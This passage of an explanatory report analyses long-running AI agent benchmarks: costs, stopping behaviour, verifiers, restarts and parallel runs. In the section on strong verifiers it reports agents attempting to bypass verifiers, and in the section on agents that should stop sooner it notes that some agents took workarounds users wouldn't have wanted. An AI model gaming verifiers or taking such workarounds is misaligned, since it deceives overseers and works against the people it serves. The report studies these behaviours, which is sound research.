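The third hour was the least productive. It took 51% of the money, because of the growing cost of rereading, but produced only 21% of the solved tasks. The first hour took 18% and produced 58%. By this measure, a task solved in the third hour cost $708, about eight times as much as one solved in the first. Caching would narrow the gap. Stopping every run after an hour would have saved 82% of the money and lost 42% of the solved tasks. That would be worthwhile if someone could cheaply complete the job by hand, but not if a finished task replaces several days of skilled work.

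### Projects that must pass every test

Larger projects have more requirements that must all be met. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, including a C compiler, a spreadsheet program and a payments service. Time limits ranged from 2 to 10 hours. It tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, for 1,300 runs. No combination completed the task in more than 30% of its runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of which now have successors.

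Many of the tasks require every test to pass. The compiler has to handle about 900 programs correctly. Another task, building a tool that helps programmers write Java, has 68,186 tests. If those tests were independent and an agent had a 99.99% chance of passing each one, it would pass them all about 0.1% of the time. A large number of tests doesn't make a task hopeless, because the tests are far from independent and a single piece of code affects thousands of them. But one uncommon case can still make a run fail.

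High token use didn't indicate that a run was close to finishing. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use. The fifth with the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth with the most passed 8.3%. This doesn't show that extra tokens did harm, because a successful run can stop while a failing one may continue for hours. The ranking also mixes models and harnesses whose token use differs widely. GPT-5.5, for example, typically used 12 times as many tokens in OpenAI's Codex harness as in Terminus 2, a simpler open-source one.

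None of the 71 scored Terminus 2 runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of those without it. This difference doesn't establish that compaction causes failure, because harder tasks and struggling agents are more likely to fill the context window and trigger compaction.

SWE-Marathon used GPT-5.5 to help classify 526 failures on ten of its tasks. In 42% of them, the agent submitted code that didn't work. Another 31% ran out of time, and 15% involved cheating. In 8%, the agent stopped too early, and 4% were mainly due to inadequate self-testing. Timeouts made up a much larger share, 79%, in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where the limit was 90 minutes. The tasks also differ, but one would expect this gap if more time let agents submit work that then failed because of hidden defects. Agents in SWE-Marathon also didn't know their time limit, which makes it hard to reserve time for final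 checks.

GPT-5.5 judged that 524 of the 526 failures involved weak testing by the agent. Desai and colleagues suggest that better local tests could plausibly have exposed the defects. That may be right, but GPT-5.5 had already seen the verifier's output, and it's easy to name a test that would have caught a failure once the failure is known, whereas the agent had to think of the test beforehand.

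### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, has 32 steps that serve as milestones towards a final goal, so the number completed shows how far an agent gets with 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first full completions. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

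Those figures imply that the seven unfinished attempts by Mythos Preview averaged about 18 of the 32 steps, with about 14 still to go. The overall average of 22 steps combines a few complete runs with others that stopped much earlier, so it doesn't show that the model usually fails close to the end.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be due to chance. However, there is other evidence of improvement, as the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

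Finishing The Last Ones required a large token budget, but Opus 4.6 failed even with 100 million tokens. AISI expected the first version of Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's performance plateaued short of all 32 steps, so some of its unfinished runs apparently failed because the model was stuck, not because it ran out of tokens.

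Real networks would be harder to attack. The simulation has no active defenders, and agents face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

### Long runs that did finish

Some very long runs have completed tasks where partial progress would have been worth little. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem shows that, on most random inputs, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than classical computers need.

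Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has certified the proof. Human experts have also gone through and understood it, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after.

One missing step invalidates a proof, so this task is as strict as any software test suite. But mathematics avoids some of the difficulties of finishing a software project. A proof checker rejects gaps that an ordinary test might miss. A proved lemma also stays proved no matter what comes later, whereas a late change to a program can break a working feature. These advantages make extra time more useful, although one success isn't enough to estimate how often three-day runs succeed.

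*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that when OpenAI staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The other 54% in October either needed help or remained unfinished.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. This may be partly because serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system at the same time. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the percentages don't apply to research work in general.

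### What a strong verifier adds

A verifier can keep an agent working after the agent wrongly concludes that it has finished. In version 2.0 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra typically first claimed completion after 7 minutes, but its median solved task took 24 minutes. Many of its successes therefore probably followed at least one rejected claim. An ordinary harness would have ended the run at the first claim.

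Rejecting a model's claim that it had finished often wasn't enough to get the task completed. On tasks they never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed completion an average of 24 times and MiniMax M3 an average of 58. Runs that never passed produced 92% of all the claims. One long failure can produce dozens of claims, so this figure is not the share of runs that failed this way.

An agent also needs to know what is wrong. In AISI's tests with feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 31% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer despite being told each time that it was wrong. The feedback did not describe the defect. A list of failing tests would help the agent find the defect, and rerunning the whole list after each repair would show whether the repair had broken anything else.

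However, if detailed feedback lets the agent see every test, it can write code that passes those tests without doing the job. Most SWE-Marathon tasks therefore give agents some visible tests and use stricter hidden ones for the final grade.

Strong verifiers also prevent cheating from counting as completion. Desai and colleagues found that agents tried a shortcut in 13.8% of runs, and in 10.2% they submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the verifier. The rate ranged from zero for MiniMax M2.7 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5. None of the 132 bypass attempts passed, though a weaker verifier might have counted some of those runs as finished. The audit could only find cheating that left a trace, so the real rate may be higher.

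Even a strict verifier can miss requirements that nobody thought to test. In one SWE-Marathon run, an agent built a copy of the workplace chat program Slack that passed all the automated checks of the server and its communication protocols. But when another agent tried to use the program in a browser as part of the benchmark, the registration window wouldn't go away, so users couldn't reach the chat.

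## When do agents stop, and does making them continue help?

In most harnesses, the agent decides when to end a run, and it often leaves much of its budget unused. Zheng and colleagues studied AutoLab and FrontierSWE runs that show when agents stopped, how well they were doing at that point, and what agents achieved in similar runs by continuing.

AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, including solving puzzles, training models and speeding up code for graphics chips, with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models attempted each task three times, and the researchers kept the 665 runs that had complete records and no technical interruptions. FrontierSWE gives agents 20 hours for each of 34 software tasks. One task, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, is to rewrite the version-control program git in the programming language Zig. Nine models produced 1,517 public runs, and most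 of the FrontierSWE results below come from the 724 that have a complete record of grades. Both benchmarks score the best version from each run, even if the agent later made the work worse.

### When agents stop

Agents ended 66% of the AutoLab runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the time budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the deadline, at a median of 53%. FrontierSWE doesn't record why runs end, but nearly all of these runs ended soon after a graded submission, so the agents probably stopped by choice.

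Models differ a lot in how long they keep working. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs itself and typically used 21% of the budget. GLM-5.2 ended 38% of its runs itself and typically used the whole budget.

Agents tend to stop right after submitting work, whether or not it improved their score. The last submission before a stop set a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs. Once Zheng and colleagues accounted for how recently an agent had submitted work, neither its score nor its recent progress predicted whether it would stop.

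On AutoLab, agents claimed completion in 87% of their closing messages, and in about a quarter they claimed that the result was optimal or that more work would add little. The stronger claim was somewhat informative, since another run of the same model on the same task beat 24% of the runs that ended with it, compared with 46% of the runs where the agent claimed only completion.

About 11% of the stops were unintended. The agent announced its next step without taking it, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. None of these responses contained a real tool call, so the harness treated the runs as finished. Other runs of the same model overtook 66% of these runs. A harness could probably detect many of these cases with a simple check and tell the agent to continue.

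### What similar runs gained by continuing

A stopped run doesn't show what the agent would have achieved with more time. Zheng and colleagues estimated this by comparing matched runs, which had the same model, task and elapsed time and differed only in how they had gone up to that point.

For each run that ended early, the researchers looked for other runs that were still working at that moment and had scores within 5 points of its own. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab (95% interval 2.2 to 7.7) and 7.2 on FrontierSWE (4.6 to 9.3).

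The agents determined which runs continued, so this isn't an experiment. An agent that kept working may have had a promising idea that the agent that stopped lacked, so forcing the one that stopped to continue might gain less. Stricter matching on AutoLab, including on recent progress, still gave gains of 4.7 to 8.4 points, so obvious differences between the runs don't explain the result. But two programs with the same score can differ in how easy they are to improve. There is good evidence that many agents stopped when they could still have improved their results, but weaker evidence of how much they could have gained.

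### Dry spells and headroom

A harness that overrides an agent's decision to stop needs another signal for whether to continue the run. The obvious one is how long the run has gone without a new best score. Engineers similarly often end model training when results haven't improved for a while.

A stopping rule based only on how long an agent has gone without a new best score would have treated two GLM-5.2 runs on one AutoLab task alike, although one had much more left to gain. At 35% of the budget, each had gone about 10% of the budget without a new best. The run with 65 points at that stage later gained another 22.7, while the run with 91 points gained 1.0.

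What separates them is headroom, the distance between a run's best score and a reference score for the task:

*g* = *R* − *B*

where *B* is the run's best score and *R* is the reference. Zheng and colleagues mostly set *R* at the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task. The choice doesn't matter when comparing two runs on the same task, since the run at 65 has 26 points more headroom than the run at 91 for any *R*.

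Each time a dry spell doubled in length, the odds of a new best in the next 2.5% of the budget fell by 8% on AutoLab and 26% on FrontierSWE, though the AutoLab effect could be close to zero. Longer dry spells had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement, but more headroom predicted a larger one. If a run was 10 points further behind, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. The average improvement was 14.2 points on AutoLab and 9.9 on FrontierSWE.

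Much of the effect of headroom comes from runs that have barely scored. Among runs with at least 5 points, the extra gain from being 10 points behind is 1.2 and 1.5 points over the next tenth of the budget, about half as large as across all runs. This is probably because an agent's first working version can take it from zero to a respectable score at once. The smaller effect still matters, since runs with at least 5 points gained an average of only 2.5 and 2.0 points over the same period.

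### When it is optimal to stop

Zheng and colleagues used these patterns to work out when a harness should end a run. Their model divides the run into steps, each of which costs *c* points' worth of time. In step *k*, the agent sets a new best with probability *π*ₖ(*x*), where *x* is the length of the current dry spell. The expected size of that improvement is *μ*(*g*), where *g* is the headroom. One more step is therefore worth, on average,

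*π*ₖ(*x*) · *μ*(*g*) − *c*

The model makes two assumptions. The chance of a new best never rises as the run gets older or the dry spell gets longer, and the expected size of an improvement depends only on headroom and never falls as headroom grows. Under these assumptions:

- If *π*ₖ(*x*) · *μ*(*g*) > *c*, the harness should continue.
- If *π*ₖ(0) · *μ*(*g*) ≤ *c*, it should stop, even if the run has just improved.
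- Otherwise, the length of the dry spell can tip the decision.

An agent should continue if the next step alone is worth taking. It should stop if the next step wouldn't be worth taking even with a chance of improvement of *π*ₖ(0), the chance of a new best immediately after an improvement. This is the highest the chance can be, and neither it nor the headroom can increase, so no later step would be worth taking either. In the remaining cases, the next step alone isn't worth taking, but an improvement would raise the chance of another and might make the following steps worthwhile.

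Suppose the chance of a new best is 10% right after an improvement and 5% after a long dry spell, an improvement covers half the headroom on average, and a step is worth running only if its expected gain exceeds 0.5 points. With more than 20 points of headroom, the harness should continue even after the long dry spell, because the expected gain is more than 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. With 10 points or less, it should stop even if the agent has just improved, because the expected gain is at most 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points. The dry spell affects the decision only when the headroom is between 10 and 20 points.

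The case for headroom as the better signal depends on the rates in the data, because the theorem alone doesn't establish it. If a long dry spell cut the chance of a new best to 1%, the upper threshold in this example would be 100 points, and the dry spell could matter for nearly every run. Using rates estimated from other models' runs, Zheng and colleagues found that ignoring the dry spell would have left the decision unchanged at 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE. The theorem covers only whether to stop a run, not whether a fresh start would use the time better.

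### Testing the rules on recorded runs

Since most versions of the work had scores, the researchers could test harness rules without running any agents. To test a rule that stops at 40% of the budget, they took the run's best score up to that point. To test a restart, they switched to another recorded run of the same model on the same task. For example, if an agent quits at 30% of the budget with 60 points, the replay gives the remaining 70% to a second recorded run. If that run reaches 75 points within that 70%, the final result is 75.

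| Rule | AutoLab | FrontierSWE | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits | +4.4 | +3.5 | One run with the same time limit |
| Restart on quits and after dry spells | −4.6 | −11.5 | Restarting only on quits |
| Stop on headroom, restart on quits | +5.9 | +5.4 | Best simpler rule, with half the budget used on average |
| Restart on quits, return the last attempt | −7.7 | −8.6 | One run with the same time limit |

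Restarting an agent after it quits makes use of the time it left over. The restarts added agent time equal to about a quarter of a task budget on AutoLab and a fifth on FrontierSWE, which costs more for anyone who pays by the token. At equal agent time, restarting did about as well on AutoLab as the best fixed division of the time into shorter runs, and 9.6 points better on FrontierSWE. It helped most with agents that stopped early, such as GPT-5.5, which gained 13.4 points on AutoLab.

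Restarting a run after it had gone a set share of its budget without improvement did no better than tuned simple rules at equal agent time, for any threshold between 5% and 30%. A restart discards the code, test results and partial solutions the run has built up. Even after 30% of the budget without improvement, continuing an AutoLab run beat a fresh start by 6.2 points. The restart rule used up the available recorded runs faster, which could have made it look worse than it is. But on the FrontierSWE tasks with five recorded runs per model, the rule still lost 10 points when the replay could use all five.

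The headroom rule checks a run every 2.5% of the budget. It estimates how much the run will gain over the next 10% of the budget from other models' runs that had similar headroom at a similar stage, and ends the run if the expected gain per unit of time is too low. Ending a run can't raise its own score, but when tasks share a budget, the time saved on one can be used on another. On AutoLab, the rule reached an average of 69.2 points with half the budget, while the simpler rules needed three-quarters of it to score nearly as high. When every task can use its full budget, the advantage falls to 2.1 points on AutoLab and 1.3 on FrontierSWE.

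When the researchers used dry spells instead of headroom in the same procedure, the gains at half the budget fell to 2.6 and 1.2 points. Using both signals added at most half a point to the gains from headroom alone.

The drawback of using headroom is that it needs scores from other runs on the same task as a reference. Benchmarks have these, as do companies that give agents the same job repeatedly, but someone who asks an agent to build a new program usually doesn't. With the maximum possible score as the reference instead, the gain at half the budget was 2.4 points on AutoLab and 0.6 on FrontierSWE, where it could easily be zero. Restarting when an agent quits doesn't require scores from other runs, but it does require a verifier that can pick the best attempt. A harness that restarts and then returns the last attempt does much worse than one that never restarts.

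All of these results assume that an agent would work the same way if it had less time. This is plausible, since agents checked the clock in only 10% of AutoLab runs, but the replays can't confirm it. The replays also leave out the time needed for grading and for setting up a restart. No one told the agents in these runs to continue after they quit, so the replays can't show whether that would work better than a restart.

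### How early stops distort performance curves

A run's score stays fixed after the run ends, so ended runs flatten the average score curve even if the remaining agents improve as fast as before. The curve's slope at any moment is the share of runs still going multiplied by their average rate of improvement.

On AutoLab, the slope fell from 79.7 points per budget in an early period (10% to 35% of the budget) to 9.1 in a late one (60% to 100%). Over the same interval, the share of runs still working fell from 81% to 44%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it possible to divide up the drop:

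ln(0.81 / 0.44) / ln(79.7 / 9.1) ≈ 0.28

Runs that ended account for about 28% of the late flattening in the AutoLab curve, and slower progress in the runs that continued accounts for the other 72%. Most of the flattening therefore reflects diminishing returns, but attributing all of it to them would overestimate how quickly agents run out of improvements.

Early stopping also changes which model looks best. The table shows how much each model gained after the first 5% of the budget, per unit of time it was allowed and per unit of time it actually worked.

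| Model | Typical share of budget used | Gain per budget allowed (rank) | Gain per budget worked (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

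The last column favors models that stop early, because most progress comes near the start of a run. The researchers therefore also compared the models between 5% and 20% of the budget, when at least 77% of each model's runs were still going. Gemini 3.1 Pro still came first and GPT-5.5 came third, so both models did make fast progress.

The benchmark's paper, *AutoLab* (2026), concludes that persistence in testing and editing is the main predictor of success, and credits it for Claude Opus 4.6's lead. This fits the ranking by time allowed. But a harness can supply some of the persistence a model lacks. In the replays, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 9.2 points with single runs, but GPT-5.5 led by 3.4 points with restarts after quitting. The 3.4-point lead could be due to chance.

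### Making agents continue

Some harnesses have a stop hook, which blocks an agent's attempt to finish and prompts it to keep working. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) used one in 12-hour runs on 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, mathematics, office work and games. Agents made to continue kept improving, but more slowly. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. Across the five models tested, between 26% and 39% of the progress made after the second hour came in the last six hours.

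The average scores closely follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time:

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *S*_max is the score the curve levels off towards, *t*_mid is the time to reach half of that score, and *β* sets how steep the rise is. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point for all five models. ByteDance Seed explains the shape with a theory in which each solved part of a task helps unlock its neighbours. The close fit is weak evidence for that theory because several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The formula could still help someone decide how long to run a large set of tasks.

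It is much less useful for a single run, where progress comes in jumps. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal and finished with 67 points. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Its largest gain, from about 52 to 60 points, came between the fourth and fifth hours, after it worked out which part of the analysis was losing it the most points.

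No agent in *EdgeBench* was allowed to stop early, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much the stop hook added. A smaller test on 14 tasks compared three ways of keeping an agent working for the full 12 hours. The first was the standard stop hook. In the second, the agent set itself a goal and kept it active until it had validated the result. The third, called a Ralph loop, repeatedly started a new agent on the same files with a written progress record. In that order, GPT-5.5 averaged 42.6, 43.1 and 43.4 points, and GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6. The results varied so much from task to task that they don't show which method is best.

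Newer models also stop too soon. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 12 or 24 hours to speed up or otherwise improve the software that trains and runs AI models. In three runs where the agent declared it had finished and the stop hook made it continue, the score later rose by 24.8% (GLM 5.3 Flash), 14.0% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 7.3% (GPT-6 Astra). Hu and colleagues picked these runs as examples, so the runs show that forcing an agent to continue can raise its score, but not that it usually does.

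In 135 of all 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of the budget. The median gain was only about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, the agent also set a new best after going at least a quarter of the budget without one, and 29 of those improvements were larger than 1%. A Qwen 3.8 Flash run stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours before reaching 8.58.

These tasks suit forced continuation unusually well. Many of their scores, such as processing speed, have no fixed maximum, so an agent can nearly always find something to improve. The benchmark also keeps the best version, so a bad change late in the run wastes time but doesn't lower the final score.

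### Continuing without losing track

An agent that has to continue may just repeat itself. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding a set number of matching items, between 10 and 100, in a software project. A verifier counted only distinct, valid items. The paper compared an ordinary harness, one that prevented the agent from finishing below the target, and one that also tracked what the agent had already searched and submitted.

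Preventing agents from finishing early wasn't enough to make them reliably meet large targets, as they kept submitting the same items. In one ordinary harness, about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's submissions were duplicates, and it met the target in 17% of runs. With tracking, duplicates disappeared and the success rate rose to 69–78%, depending on the model and harness. On a second set of tasks, a backlog of small data jobs, agents never met the target in the ordinary harness or the one that blocked early finishes. They met it in 25–50% of runs in a harness that tracked the backlog.

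The tracking harness keeps a record of the agent's work and also moves the agent to the next unseen page if it repeats a search, so part of the improvement comes from the harness. This is a reasonable way to build a product, but it makes the improvement weaker evidence of the model's own persistence. Commercial agents also had trouble. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 solved many tasks with a target of 50 items but only three of nine with a target of 100. These models are several versions old, and newer ones may do better.

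### Agents that should stop sooner

On shorter coding tasks, agents often continue long after they have solved the problem. *Termination Lag* (2026) tested five models on three benchmarks and found that a median of 35–60% of the steps in a successful run came after the first correct patch. The agents spent most of those steps checking their work and exploring the code, and some later edits broke the fix. Some of this checking was reasonable, because an agent can't be certain that its patch is correct.

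*Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined what happens after an agent's own tests first pass. For Qwen3.6-27B, work after that point accounted for 42% of the cost in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, and 66% in the fuller SWE-agent. Stopping at that point lowered success by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 in SWE-agent, where the agent revised its patch more often after a pass. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more than they fixed, so stopping early helped. A stopping rule tuned for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

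Agents also keep working on tasks they will fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own record, one turn at a time, and asked how much more of the budget it would need or whether success was now impossible. In failed runs, the models still considered the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

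The models' warnings were useful when they came. Ending a run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% of the tokens in failed runs for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64% for GPT-5.2 Instant. It would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points across the five models. That could be worthwhile for long runs, since most of the spending in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 went to tasks the models never solved. But Lin and colleagues used much smaller budgets (2,500 tokens for a puzzle), and their savings don't account for asking the question at every turn. The result needs to be tested on runs that last for hours.

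Sometimes an agent can't finish a task without outside help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied eight models on such tasks. In nearly every run that needed help, enough evidence of the problem appeared, usually within a few steps, yet 34% of runs still used up the whole budget. Some agents tried workarounds that the user wouldn't have wanted. When the researchers added a tool for requesting help, the share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%. A stop hook that accepts only finished work would push these agents to keep working when they need help, so a harness that refuses early stops should also let the agent report that it is blocked.

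## Is it better to run one agent longer or several agents?

A harness can put extra compute into one longer run, which is called serial scaling, or into separate runs, which is called parallel scaling. It can divide the budget among several runs from the start, or give the leftover time to a new run when an agent quits early. Only a longer run can build on its own earlier work, but separate runs may try different approaches, and they finish sooner when they run at the same time.

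### The mathematics of repeated attempts

If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of several independent runs succeeds is 65% with 10 runs, 88% with 20 and 99% with 40. Each extra run adds less than the one before because it matters only if all the earlier runs failed. The first run adds 10 percentage points, the eleventh 3.5 and the twenty-first 1.2.

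Repeated runs help less than independent attempts would because runs of the same model share its weaknesses. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, but ten runs per task solve only 45% of the tasks, and no number of runs solves more than 50%. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 look more like this example than like independent coin flips.

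The formula also counts a task as solved if any run succeeded, whether or not anyone can tell which one. Someone who picks one of ten results at random is still right only 10% of the time. A verifier solves this problem, but an imperfect one limits the gain. Suppose it accepts every correct result and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The first result it accepts is correct with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

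With *p* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.05, an accepted result has a 69% chance of being right. More runs make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they don't raise that chance.

### Choosing without a verifier

When there is no verifier, a language model can compare the results. This is hard for coding agents because the record of a run is long and contains a lot of routine output. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise each of 16 runs and compare the summaries in pairs in a knockout tournament, with eight votes per comparison. The model never saw the test results. On TerminalBench, the average run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the tournament winner. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the figures were 67.4% and 73.6%.

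The model chose better from summaries than from full records, and better when it compared runs two at a time than when it compared all 16 at once. But *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, an earlier study by the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), got its best results when the model judged all the candidates together. Sixteen coding runs may contain too much detail to judge together. The OPPO team also found that more varied runs helped, as one would expect if shared weaknesses limit the gain.

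Some attempts can't be repeated. For example, an agent can't change a customer's booking 16 times and keep the best result. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) simulates the attempts instead, using a model that predicts how the environment would respond to each action, scores the predicted outcomes and selects a candidate. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.3% of the time with one simulated attempt, 59.5% with four and 65.3% with 16. By the formula, two independent attempts with perfect selection would have reached 77%.

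### One deep run or ten shallow ones

More runs usually use more tokens, so a fair comparison keeps the total budget fixed. McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison with the runs from AISI's budget study. They divided the same number of tokens among one, two, five or ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. The table shows success rates at the largest budget for each benchmark, and the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

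| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs overtake one at (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Parallel runs helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks and least where the agent works in an environment that keeps its state, such as a folder of code. A run can answer a question within a few thousand tokens, but in a software project each run first has to read the code and set up its tools, so ten runs do this setup ten times. The FrontierMath gain is only about a third of one problem, so it may be due to chance.

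Extra runs produce large gains on medical conversations and exam questions, but these gains are the hardest to use because such tasks usually come without a verifier. Software tasks often have one, but extra runs add much less there.

On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from parallel runs, although each trend is based on only six models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. These models seem to make better use of a long run, so shortening it reduces their performance more.

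### When a long run falls behind fresh ones

Repeated sampling also provides a standard for judging a single long run. Suppose one player submits the best of *a* independent attempts by an agent and another submits the best of *b*. Each of the *a* + *b* attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first player wins with probability

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

When each player's best attempt counts, a player with twice as many attempts as its opponent wins two times out of three. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings in chess, that is a lead of about 120 points, however many attempts the players started with. With repeated sampling, Elo therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Continuing a long run is a better use of tokens than starting a new attempt while the run's rating climbs faster than this line, and a worse use once it climbs more slowly.

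Researchers used this method to compare agents with people on a problem from AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, a two-week programming contest. Contestants wrote programs that draw rectangles on a grid to earn points, and nobody knows the maximum score. The contest was in 2022, before coding agents could help. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five 24-hour runs, and the harness resumed any run that stopped early.

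The agents improved quickly for a few hours, then leveled off within 24 hours and fell behind the repeated-sampling line, even though a run could use up to 100 million tokens. The top human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days and finished far ahead.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The researchers chose the contestants by their final ranking, which favours people who kept improving. The agents had one day rather than two weeks, the comparison covers a single problem, and both models now have successors. The finding that agents fell behind their own repeated sampling doesn't depend on the choice of contestants, so it is more reliable.

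The follow-up paper, *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026), compares coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens with the same repeated sampling baseline. According to *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up found that agents at first improve faster than repeated sampling but fall below it as sessions grow. Several shorter sessions can therefore beat one long session with the same total budget.

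### Teams of agents

Agents working in parallel can also share what they find. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared independent agents with teams on 12 tasks, including writing code for graphics chips, formalising a proof and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Every task had a verifier. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, and each worked for 12 hours. Teammates posted results on a shared forum, and no agent was in charge.

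With a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the four tasks also attempted by a single team of 100, ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%.

Wang, Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose the scores of an agent or team follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If each team uses *c* agents, a budget of *B* agents buys *B*/*c* teams, and the expected best score is roughly

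*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln(*B*/*c*))

A higher mean raises the expected best result by the same amount. Having fewer teams reduces the second term only slightly, because that term depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of teams. With one large team, the second term is zero because there is only one result to choose from.

On one task, classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. On average, the best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. The model therefore predicts about 82 points for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams, a gain of roughly 13%, compared with a measured gain of 17%. The model correctly predicted whether teams would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It was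 less accurate on tasks where many runs failed outright or scores reached a ceiling.

With 100 agents, teams scored 27% higher on average than independent agents. Much of that gain comes from the proof task, where the best team scored 54.8 and the best independent agent scored 19.0. Without that task, the average gain is about 12%. Each task had only 10 or 11 teams, so the expected best score among ten teams is nearly the same as the best score observed.

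Running two agents that shared findings helped much more than running one agent longer on the network task, the only task where the researchers compared the two. Extending a run from 6 hours to 12 raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working for 6 hours each used the same total time and raised it by 5.4 points.

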